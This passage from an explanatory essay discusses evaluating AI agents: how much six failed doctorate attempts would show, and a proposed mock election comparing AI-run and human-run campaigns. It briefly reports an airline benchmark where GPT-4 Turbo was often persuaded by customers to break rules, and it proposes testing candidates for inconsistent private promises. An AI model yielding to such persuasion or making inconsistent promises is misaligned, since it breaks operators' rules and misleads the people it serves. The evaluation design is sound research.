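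Six attempts would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent had a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt, all six would fail about 5% of the time. With a 20% chance, all six would fail 26% of the time. Six failures would therefore be good evidence that the model doesn't usually earn a doctorate, but it might still earn one occasionally. Since attempts by one model tend to go wrong in the same way, the evidence would be somewhat weaker than these numbers suggest.

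Even six failures could be useful if the logs showed why each attempt failed. If the agents chose good questions but misread unreliable sources every time, under both scaffolds, researchers would have identified a specific missing ability. If each attempt failed for a different reason, there might be no single weakness.

### An honest test of a candidacy

An honest test of a candidacy could use a mock election. Several hundred paid volunteers would follow a month-long campaign for an imaginary town council. AI agents would run some of the campaigns and experienced campaign staff would run the others, with the same budget and the same rules about human help. All the volunteers would know that AI ran some of the campaigns, but only half would be told which. The difference between the two halves' votes would measure distrust of machines. Real AI candidacies have not separated this distrust from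 the effect of the campaign's quality.

The organisers could also measure several skills directly. They could introduce a sudden scandal and see how each campaign responds, check its claims for accuracy, and compare the promises it makes privately to different voters. Some volunteers should try to talk the candidate into an improper promise. In the airline benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to let a customer persuade it to break the rules.

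A mock election can't show whether people would trust a machine with real power, or whether it would govern well. A real campaign could test some of this if the human proxy told voters which decisions the model made and published every case where a person overruled it. The vote count would still depend on much besides the model's ability, so the log of decisions would be the more useful result.
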